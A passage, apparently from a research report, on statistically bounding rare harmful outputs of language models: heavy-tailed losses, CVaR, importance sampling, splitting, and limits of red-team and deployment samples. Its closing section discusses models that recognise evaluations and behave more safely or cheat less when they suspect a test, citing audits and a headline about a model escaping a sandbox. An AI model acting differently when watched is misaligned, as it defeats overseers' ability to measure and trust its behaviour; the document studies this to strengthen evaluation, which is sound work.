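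Even if we assume that harm has a light tail, we still have to estimate how light it is. *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter* (Liu, Xu and Xing, 2026) studies the parameter that describes tails at least as light as a normal distribution's. It shows that, without further conditions, no estimator gets close to this parameter for all such distributions. Even for variables confined to a known interval, the worst-case error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ln(n), where n is the number of observations, so going from a million observations to a trillion would reduce it by about 30%.

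### What loss data show

The data these methods need hardly exist for AI incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers 1,498 incidents and supplied the ratings in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, but a Hill estimate requires amounts, not ratings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that public incident databases rarely, if ever, give exact dollar costs. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, models of catastrophes that affect many users at once can be calibrated only by analogy with events such as cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents.

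Analysts can also set the tail by judgment. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from a distribution fitted to a comparable system without AI, such as a mechanical warehouse picker. With a small probability ε, it replaces the outcome with a draw from a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ. Experts choose ε and ξ, and revise them as incidents accumulate. This makes the assumption explicit, but extreme failures contribute ε × σ/(1 − ξ) to the mean, so raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies that contribution by five.

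Cyber losses are a natural comparison because they involve similar systems and have known costs. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. These shares fall like a power law with index 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million, and with index 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean if the power law continues forever. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concludes that many kinds of cyber loss have no finite mean. Among its 719 malicious data breaches, the average loss was 47 times the median.

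Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, combined 24 cyber catastrophes from 30 years, each costing at least $1 billion, with smaller events from insurance claims. A power law was statistically plausible, and events ten times as large were five to seven times less likely. If this refers to the chance of exceeding a given size, the power law's index is between 0.70 and 0.85. They estimated by extrapolation that an event 100 times as large as the largest of 2020–2024 would occur about once every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

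A tail index estimated from old incidents may not apply to new ones. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the index for the number of records exposed by hacking fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. A lognormal tail and a power law with a maximum fitted the recent breaches equally well, but only the second implies a largest possible breach.

### Power laws with a maximum

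Losses cannot have an infinite mean if there is a limit to how much can be lost. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to use this fact to estimate the mean size of wars. Their dataset contains 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties, they estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. This gives a tail index of about 0.67, which would make the mean infinite if the number of people a war could kill were not limited by the number alive.

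They therefore transformed casualties Y, rescaled to today's population, by

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the lowest value considered and H is the world population, 7.2 billion. Z is almost equal to Y for every war on record, but goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to Z and converted it back into a distribution for Y, which has a finite mean. For conflicts above 145,000 casualties, this "shadow mean" was 36.9 million, while the average in the data was 17.7 million. Raising H to 9 billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million.

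Cirillo and Taleb applied the same transformation to 72 historical epidemics. In *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (Corral, 2020), Álvaro Corral objected that nothing in the data supports the way it bends the tail near H. He kept their index of 0.617 and changed only how the tail bends. The mean death toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths then varied from 2.6 million to 25.7 million. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gave the highest value because it puts extra probability near human extinction. Cutting off the power law at H gave 17.9 million.

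The power law itself is also uncertain. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) found that data simulated from a truncated lognormal tail, which is not a power law, were indistinguishable from data on real epidemics. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) extends the analysis to other hazards whose sizes appear to follow power laws.

Cirillo and Taleb make a good case that the average of recorded losses is usually too low for such tails, since most samples miss the largest events. But Corral's comparison shows that the size of the correction depends on the unobserved part of the tail. A shadow mean is therefore an estimate under one assumed tail shape and cannot certify a bound. To get an upper bound from the maximum alone, an evaluator would have to assume that every loss beyond the observed range equals H.

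Corral concludes that calculating moments is pointless in this situation and that risk assessments should use other measures. Two common candidates are quantiles and conditional value-at-risk.

### Quantiles and conditional value-at-risk

A quantile, the score that only a fraction q of runs exceeds, can be bounded without assumptions about the tail. It is known in finance as value-at-risk. The highest score in 3/q independent runs is an upper bound on it with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as in the zero-failure rule. For example, the highest score in 3 million runs bounds the severity that one run in a million exceeds.

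Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average score among the worst fraction q of runs. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use an equivalent definition, the smallest value over all t of

t + E[(X − t)₊]/q.

If the failure rate r is below q, the worst fraction q of runs contains every failure, so CVaR equals mean harm divided by q, or E[X]/q. In the running example with index 1.5, the worst 1 in 10,000 runs have an average score of 0.00003/0.0001 = 0.3. A hidden failure with probability ε and severity S adds about εS/q to CVaR, so CVaR needs a tail condition for the same reason the mean does.

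Mulumudi and colleagues assume a bound on the moment of order 1 + λ for some λ of at most 1, and prove that under this assumption no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−λ/(1+λ)). They also show that a single observation can change which option has the lowest CVaR in the data, even when one option is truly better by a clear margin. One extreme run can therefore change which of two models an evaluator chooses, whether the evaluator compares them by CVaR or by average.

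Capping also works for CVaR. For any t fixed in advance, the formula above gives an upper bound, and Gaffke's method can bound the expectation in that formula because the capped excess lies between 0 and B − t. With t = 0, the result is the bound on the capped mean, divided by q.

| Target | Needs a tail condition? | 95% upper bound after a million clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | no | 0.000003 |
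| Score that one run in 100,000 exceeds | no | 0 |
| Capped mean, B = 1,000 | no | 0.0030 |
| CVaR of capped scores, worst 1 in 10,000 | no | 30 |
| Mean harm | yes | none without one |
| CVaR of uncapped scores | yes | none without one |

Srivastava's framework allows value-at-risk and CVaR only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and otherwise calls for stress scenarios and bounds. This restriction is sensible for CVaR, but it is stricter than necessary for a quantile such as value-at-risk, provided there are at least 3/q independent runs.

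### Reporting the bound for several tails

If nobody can establish the tail, the evaluator can report how the bound on mean harm depends on it. The remainder beyond the cap equals the exceedance rate P(X > B) times the average amount by which those scores exceed B, their mean excess. Runs can bound the exceedance rate, so only the mean excess has to be assumed. A report could then state:

*With 95% confidence, mean harm per run is at most U + Q × e, provided that scores above B exceed it by no more than e on average.*

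Here U is Gaffke's bound on the capped mean and Q is the Clopper–Pearson bound on P(X > B), each with an error probability of 0.025. If scores beyond B follow a power law with index a above 1, then e = B/(a − 1). If, in addition, no score can exceed a ceiling H, and larger scores count as H, then

e = B × (1 − (B/H)^(a−1)) / (a − 1),

which also works for a below 1 and becomes B × ln(H/B) at a = 1.

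For the million runs with ten failures and a cap of 10, U is 0.0000659 and Q is 0.0000037. The next table gives the resulting bounds, with and without a ceiling of one million.

| Assumed tail beyond B = 10 | Bound, no ceiling | Bound, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No score above 10 | 0.000066 | 0.000066 |
| Power law, index 2.5 | 0.000090 | 0.000090 |
| Power law, index 1.5 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
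| Power law, index 1.2 | 0.00025 | 0.00023 |
| Power law, index 1 | infinite | 0.00049 |
| Power law, index 0.7 | infinite | 0.0038 |

The 5% chance of sampling error applies to the table as a whole because every row uses the same U and Q. Readers can therefore choose a row after seeing the results, but the evaluator must fix B beforehand. The report should give the evidence for each plausible row, such as a tested spending limit or losses from a named comparison. For example, an index of 0.7 is at the low end of what Henderson and colleagues found for cyber catastrophes.

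In the table, raising the ceiling from one million to ten million changes the bound by about 0.1% at a tail index of 1.5 but doubles it at 0.7. When the tail is that heavy, the evaluator has to justify the ceiling as carefully as the index.

It also helps to report the tail index at which the decision would change. If the budget for mean harm is 0.0002 per run and there is no ceiling, these results meet it only if the mean excess is at most 36, which corresponds to an index of about 1.28 or more. The 50 losses above gave an interval of 1.11 to 1.94, so they can't show whether the index is high enough. If the estimate stayed at 1.5, about 120 losses would be enough to show that it is, at 95% confidence for the index alone. Collecting that many from the system's own failures, at a rate of 0.00001, would take about 12 million runs. The power law would still have to continue beyond the largest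 observed loss.

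## Estimating rarer failures of language models with fewer samples

Collecting enough rare failures to learn about them can take millions of runs, but researchers have developed methods for language models that need far fewer. Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Splitting devotes more of the samples to cases that seem close to a failure. Extrapolation measures how risk grows across a small set of prompts and extends the trend.

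In tests, one importance-sampling method has estimated probabilities near one in a billion to within a factor of ten. But accuracy in tests does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere, because each method replaces most of the direct samples with an assumption about outputs that nobody has seen. If that assumption is wrong, a dangerous model can look safe.

Most of this work fixes one prompt, so the failure rate r is a probability over the model's random outputs to that prompt.

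### How importance weights remove the bound on one run

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model, or sampling model, gives it. Let Z(y) equal 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator draws n outputs from the sampling model and computes

estimate of r = (1/n) × [Z(y₁)w(y₁) + … + Z(yₙ)w(yₙ)], where w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

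The importance weight w(y) corrects for the altered probabilities, so a failure that the sampling model produces 1,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The expected value of Z × w is the sum of q(y) × p(y)/q(y) over all failing outputs, which is the sum of p(y), or r. The estimate is therefore unbiased if the sampling model can produce every failure that the original can.

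As noted earlier, McDiarmid's inequality gives no bound, even for yes-or-no failures, if the weights have no known limit. These weights can be enormous for language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that w is therefore a product of one ratio per token. If the sampling model gives each of 100 tokens 90% of its original probability, the weight is (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000.

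Suppose a coding model can leak a password by printing it on the screen or by writing it to a log file. The sampling model prints it half the time but almost never logs it. For simplicity, all leaks of the same kind have the same weight.

| Failure | Probability, original model | Probability, sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the password | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Logs the password | 0.00009 | 0.000001 | 90 |

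The true failure rate is 0.0001. In 99.9% of evaluations with 1,000 outputs, about 500 outputs print the password and none log it. The estimate is then about 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 3%. In the other 0.1% of evaluations, an output logs the password and the estimate is about 0.09, which is 900 times the true rate. The average estimate over all evaluations equals the true rate, but almost every evaluation underestimates it.

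The true standard error is 0.0028, about 9,000 times the apparent one. Yang and colleagues give a formula that shows where it comes from:

variance of the estimate = (r²/n) × [(1 − f)/f + D/f].

Here f is the sampling model's failure rate, and D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the two models differ in the kinds of failures they produce. The first term is large when the sampling model rarely fails, and the second is large when its kinds of failures differ greatly from the other model's. In the example, f is 0.5, so the first term is 1, while D is about 405,000, so the second term is about 810,000. An evaluator who sees only printed passwords would estimate D as zero, because all the observed weights are equal.

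Another common check is to average the weights of all outputs, including the harmless ones, which should give about 1. Missing the logged passwords typically lowers this average by only 0.00009, while random variation changes it by about 0.03.

### Mixing in the original model

The evaluator can cap the weights by drawing a fraction κ of the outputs from the original model. For each output, a random choice with probability κ decides whether the original model writes the whole output; otherwise the sampling model writes it. The weight becomes

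w(y) = p(y) / (κp(y) + (1 − κ)q(y)) ≤ 1/κ.

The cap holds because the denominator is at least κp(y). This weight is a special case of the mixture weights in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator has to compute the probability of each output under both models, whichever model generated it.

With κ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, and the weight of a logged password falls from 90 to 9.1. The variance falls from 81 times that of direct sampling to about 8 times. The cap on weights keeps the variance below about 1/κ times that of direct sampling, no matter how poor the sampling model is. If the sampling model is good, mixing multiplies the average squared weighted score by at most 1/(1 − κ), or 1.11 here.

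Sampling from the mixture still usually misses the logged passwords. They now make up about one output in 100,000, so 99% of evaluations with 1,000 outputs contain none, and the estimate is again about 0.00001. But the evaluator can now compute a valid upper bound, because weighted scores lie between 0 and 1/κ. When the observed scores are small, Gaffke's bound from the previous section is about the estimate plus 3.0/(κn). For 1,000 outputs and κ = 0.1, that is 0.03, the same bound that the roughly 100 outputs from the original model would give alone if none failed.

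Reducing this margin to 0.00001 takes 3 million outputs with κ = 0.1 and 600,000 with κ = 0.5, whereas direct sampling needs 300,000 runs with no failures. So the mixture can give a good estimate with few outputs and prevents the worst errors, but it needs more outputs than direct sampling to produce a certificate.

The random choice between the two models has to apply to a whole output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead mixes the two models' probabilities at every token, giving the original a share α. The sampling model can then produce everything the original can, but the weight of a T-token output is capped only at (1/α)^T. For 100 tokens, the cap is about 38,000 with α = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ with α = 0.5.

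### How accurate importance sampling has been

To make the sampling model in that study, the researchers copy the original model and shift the copy's internal activations toward the behavior they want to measure. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings, aiming to match the failures that the original model would produce. They can also switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens, which makes all later ratios 1, so the weight stops changing.

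The study covered five models and 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, four of the five answered at most 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random answers per request, every model had answered at least 17.9% of the requests harmfully at least once. The researchers compared importance sampling estimates from 1,000 weighted outputs with the rates in those 10,000 direct samples. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy, and could estimate probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 samples.

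At such low rates, the direct counts are not a reliable reference. A request with r = 0.0001 produces one failure in 10,000 answers on average, and none 37% of the time. Because the comparison excluded requests with no failures, the average reference rate for the remaining requests is 58% too high at r = 0.0001 and about ten times the true rate at r = 0.00001. The results are therefore good evidence of accuracy for rates well above 0.0001, but weaker evidence near it.

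Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probability they could calculate another way. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a given word in a short continuation. The model assigns this word a probability at each position, whether or not it then writes the word. Adding these probabilities until the word first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability from every ordinary run, including runs that never contain the word. The resulting reference probabilities were accurate to about 1% even for the rarest words.

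Iterative Unalignment trains the sampling model instead of shifting its activations. The training rewards progress toward the event, measured for example by the average log-probability of the word, and penalizes departures from the original model's next-token probabilities. The penalty increases when the weights on the sampled outputs are too uneven. After training, the evaluator draws fresh outputs and computes the weighted estimate.

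On GPT-2 Small, a small language model, 95% of estimates made from 128 outputs each were within a factor of about 15 of the reference value for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. For 50-token outputs and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 outputs to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Training took another 38,400 outputs per event, but the method still used about 950 times less computation in total.

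The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When the event was three given words appearing in any order, which had a probability of 0.0000037, the method reduced total computation by a factor of 11. For a similar event with a probability of 0.0005, it needed 11 times as much computation as direct sampling because of the training.

Yang and colleagues also show that the usual measure of accuracy, the average squared relative error, can hide underestimates. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81. By this measure, the word whose estimates were the most scattered, and mostly far too low, showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling. They therefore measured errors in orders of magnitude and counted an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

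The sampling model may still miss important failures. Its training can favor a few easily found outputs and make the others even less likely to appear, and Yang and colleagues say that the observed weights cannot rule this out. Their word events also have an obvious measure of progress, which may not exist for a failure such as an agent deleting important data.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports clear cases of missed failures. ALE uses a model and a more safely trained version of it to define a family of models with a parameter α. The safer version has α = −1, the model itself has α = 0, and failures should be more common at higher values. ALE uses unlabeled outputs to choose a value α* at which failures are common but the failure rate is not yet leveling off. It then draws 1,024 outputs from the model at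 α*, checks each for failure, and computes two estimates.

One is the weighted estimate. The other assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate P(α) follows a straight line:

ln P(β) ≈ ln P(α*) + (β − α*) × s,

where β is the model of interest and s is the slope at α*. The slope does not require a second batch. P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average slope of ln p_α(y) among failures, where p_α(y) is the probability of output y at α. The evaluator can calculate this from the token probabilities of the failures in the batch.

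Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on security flaws in code written by versions of the model Qwen3-8B. The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, the lowest of which were a few in 100,000. The direct count included at least five failures for each of the 41 rates, so the test does not show how ALE performs when failures are too rare to count.

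In one task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 0.00012. The weighted estimate was 1.3% of the direct rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2.0% of that rate. None of the failing programs in the direct sample had appeared in the batch at α*. As in the password example, the weighted estimate was far too low but had a narrow interval. The straight-line estimate was only 31% too high.

In another experiment, moving the sampling model further from the original left the typical error almost unchanged but made one estimate 283 times too low. When the sampling model was closer to the original, a single output had supplied 99.1% of that estimate, and the new batch did not include that output.

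The straight line can also be wrong. In a task where the batch covered 90% of the failures in the direct sample, the weighted estimate was 32% too high and the straight-line estimate was five times too high. Even a small curvature can cause a large error over a long distance. If the second derivative of ln P(α) is 0.1 all the way from α* = 4.5 to −1, the line is off by a factor of 4.5. The outputs at α* can reveal the curvature there but not along the rest of the path. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning because they depend on different assumptions. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both use the same batch of failures.

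### Splitting a rare event into more common steps

Splitting avoids estimating a tiny probability all at once. Suppose a score s measures how close a case is to a failure, and a failure occurs when s reaches L_K. For increasing levels L₁, …, L_K,

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones, so one in a million can become six factors of 10%. It scores a population of samples, sets a threshold based on the scores and discards the samples below it. It then copies the survivors, changes the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If the samples in each round were independent, 1,000 per round would give a relative standard error of about 23%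 in this example. Direct sampling would need about 19 million runs for the same precision.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a different failure rate: how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token when the prompt is drawn at random. Since text is hard to change gradually, they work with the model's internal activations. They fit a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts and sample from its tail.

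They tested this on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When the error measure treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The earlier method tends to overestimate, so it could do better when the measure heavily penalized underestimates, and an evaluator worried about catastrophic failures might prefer it.

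In its ideal form, splitting is unbiased only for the distribution it samples from, which here is the fitted one. If real activations have a heavier tail than the fitted distribution, the estimate can be too low, and running the algorithm with more samples will not correct it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the original model write every token. The algorithm pauses at several points and groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations, while keeping the group's total weight unchanged.

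For example, suppose there are 100 partial outputs, each with weight 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The algorithm replaces these two with 50 copies of them, each with weight 0.02/50 = 0.0004. It reduces the other 98 to 50, each with weight 0.98/50 = 0.0196. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the outputs that end in failure.

This estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups, but bad groups make it less precise. A failure that develops from a harmless-looking beginning now has a weight of 0.0196 instead of 0.01, and fewer such beginnings remain that could lead to it. Weighted ensembles can therefore miss a failure mode much as importance sampling can.

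Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic continuations by a small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a failure rate of 0.0000124. Forty runs of the best version of the method, each with about 14,000 samples, gave an average estimate of 0.0000129, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.00002. A single run was therefore about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples. The two estimates agree this closely partly by luck, since the direct count contains only about 13 failures and the average of the forty runs has a standard error of about 25%.

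The best versions formed groups from the model's internal activations early on and from the text's toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout was worse than direct sampling. Random groups were worse still, about a fifth as efficient as direct sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, with failure rates between 0.0025 and 0.038, average estimates from five runs were within 14% to 26% of the direct counts.

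Weighted ensembles have an advantage if the definition of failure changes after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in one test, the true failure rate rose from 0.000044 to 0.00029. Estimates from two importance-sampling methods designed for the original threshold were about 60% too low, because those methods had rarely produced the outputs that counted as failures only under the new threshold. Estimates from the weighted ensembles that used internal activations were within about 2% of the true rate on average.

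Outputs in the same ensemble share beginnings, so they are not independent and the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to them. To certify a bound, we have to treat each ensemble as a single sample with a value between 0 and 1. With forty ensembles, the upper bound is about 0.07 even if every estimate is close to zero.

### Extrapolating to more prompts

A model may fail almost every time on one prompt in a million and almost never on the rest. Jones and colleagues therefore study how failure probabilities differ between prompts. For each prompt, they compute an elicitation probability, the chance that a random output shows the failure. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

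They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share of prompts with a score above ψ should satisfy

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for large ψ, with a below zero. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, they set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

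So −log₁₀ p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.0001. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, it falls to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should elicit the failure with a probability of about 0.017. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts that determine it. If the one-in-1,000 value were 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast would be about 0.18.

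In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these figures describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When the forecasts used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

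Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful output, or of a keyword in it, because it can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. The probability of any harmful answer is more relevant but takes much more computation to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* suggests using importance sampling to estimate it. The paper also shows that the choice of prompts matters. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of one request, the worst raised the estimated failure probability from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700.

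The study used such rewordings to test predictions about unseen prompts, randomly assigning 30% of 7,725 rewordings to evaluation and the rest to simulated deployment. The predictions were accurate, but rewordings of the same request appeared in both sets, so the experiment is a better test of predictions about new wordings than about new requests.

Extrapolation assumes that the highest probabilities in the evaluation already follow the trend, and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 makes the model fail every time, for a reason unrelated to the other failures. On average, 90,000 deployment prompts would contain four or five of these. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores would not reflect them. A forecast therefore can't guarantee a limit on the failure rate even if the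 two distributions are identical, and they often differ.

### Checking an estimate with held-out runs

An evaluator can test each method's main assumption on data that played no part in the estimate.

| Method | What has to hold for a reliable estimate | Check on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The sampling model produces every important kind of failure often enough | Compute the weights of failures found by direct sampling |
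| Straight line in ALE | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a line from α* to the model of interest | Measure the failure rate at a value of α in between |
| Splitting on activations | The fitted distribution is accurate far into the tail | Compare estimates for more common tokens with direct counts |
| Weighted ensembles | The groups separate dangerous beginnings from harmless ones | Repeat the whole procedure and compare the average with a direct count |
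| Extrapolation | The trend continues, and future prompts come from the same distribution | Forecast the highest probability in a larger set of new prompts |

In the password example, nine out of ten failures found by direct sampling would be logged passwords. Each has a weight of 90 under the original sampling model, while every failure in the importance sample has a weight of 0.00002. A single logged password would expose the problem, but finding one takes about 11,000 direct runs on average.

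Suppose a method reports a failure rate of 0.00001 and the evaluator wants to detect whether this estimate is ten times too low. If the true rate is 0.0001, then 30,000 direct runs have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Two or more failures would be enough to reject the reported rate at the 5% level. If none of the runs fails, the evaluator can certify with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001, but this certificate would be equally valid without the method's estimate.

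For a reported rate of one in a billion, the same check takes 300 million runs. Evaluators who cannot do that many runs can test the method on more common failures, but they have to assume that its errors do not grow as failures become rarer.

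## Applying a bound to red-team and deployment samples

Under the zero-failure rule, a million runs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.000003 with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, a judge catches every failure, and the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. Red-team and deployment samples rarely meet all of these conditions. Some violations raise the bound by a quarter, others raise it a hundredfold, and others make it impossible to set a valid bound.

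### Red-team prompts

Red teams choose prompts to cause failures, so the failure rate they measure applies to those prompts. Suppose a model fails whenever a user uploads a file format that many customers use but the red team never tried. A million red-team runs without a failure would not reveal this. Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption linking red-team prompts to users' prompts, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

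Kaur also compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity measure, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

A red-team sample can bound the failure rate in deployment if the evaluator can put an upper limit on how much more common any prompt is in deployment than in the test. If no prompt is more than 100 times as common, the failure rate in deployment is at most 100 times the red-team rate, and a million red-team runs without a failure give a bound of 0.0003 on the deployment rate.

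Evaluators can also sample attacks and ordinary traffic separately. Suppose attacks make up at most 0.1% of traffic, and the evaluator has 10,000 runs drawn like real attacks and a million drawn like ordinary traffic, all without a failure. If the bound for each group has an error probability of 0.025, the overall failure rate is at most 0.0000041 with 95% confidence. If a new jailbreak becomes popular and attacks rise to 10% of traffic, the bound from the same runs rises to 0.00004.

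A bound calculated from earlier samples may not hold against adaptive attackers, because they change their prompts after each refusal and repeat whatever works. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of finding a working attack. The failure rate then depends on how many people copy that attack, which the earlier samples didn't measure.

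The evaluator can still bound the chance that a whole attack campaign succeeds. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has completed one trial. If 50 independent campaigns of 100 prompts all fail, the success rate per campaign is at most 5.8% with 95% confidence. Incorrectly treating the 5,000 prompts as independent would give a bound of 0.06%. The 5.8% bound covers only attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

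Campaigns can still be strong evidence. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign fails to break a model, that result is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts, assuming the benchmark elicits harm at a rate of 0.001 from unsafe models and 0.0005 from acceptable ones. To learn how good a campaign is, evaluators have to try it on a model with a known weakness. If it finds the weakness only 20% of the time, five campaigns in a row will all miss it 33% of the time.

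### Deployment logs

Deployment logs match real use better than red-team samples do, but they cover past users, past tools and usually an older model. OpenAI says the traffic in its replay method is representative only of risks above a certain prevalence, whereas targeted tests can look for behaviors that are extremely rare in deployment.

If a fraction ε of future traffic is unlike anything in the logs, the bound on the failure rate rises by up to ε. For example, if one conversation in 100,000 is of a new kind, the bound can rise from 0.000003 to 0.000013. A new tool can affect far more traffic than that. It can also raise mean harm even if the failure rate stays the same, for instance when a wrong answer that used to waste a minute now triggers a payment.

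Runs of an old model without failures don't bound the failure rate of its successor. Replaying old conversations with the new model helps, but the replay starts from situations the old model led to. An agent that makes different choices will encounter different files, websites and errors.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently in tests than in deployment because it detects the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the best classifier ranked a test prompt above a deployment prompt more than 70% of the time.

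Model outputs also include statements that the task may be a test. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), reports that an audit by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found such statements in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for its predecessor. In a separate evaluation of a DeepSeek model, signs of test recognition appeared in 77–95% of samples when the safety conflict was obvious and in 25–67% when the task looked like ordinary engineering or research.

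Recognition matters to a bound only if it changes behavior, and the evidence on this is mixed.

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a test prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1 only went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.
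- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. The correct and incorrect objectives shifted performance substantially in opposite directions.
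- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

Suppose a model behaves safely whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 41.1% of the tests it would otherwise fail. Evaluators then see only 58.9% of its failures, and the upper bound on its failure rate after a million clean runs rises from 3 per million to 5.1 per million. If it recognizes 95% of those tests, the bound is 60 per million, and if it recognizes all of them, the clean runs provide no bound. How often a model says it suspects a test is an imperfect guide to these percentages, because it can say so without changing its behavior, or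 recognize a test without saying so.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 also uses internal readouts. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), these readouts linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. Without knowing the direction and size of that change, an evaluator can't correct the bound, and running the same recognizable test more often won't help.

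### Many answers to the same prompt

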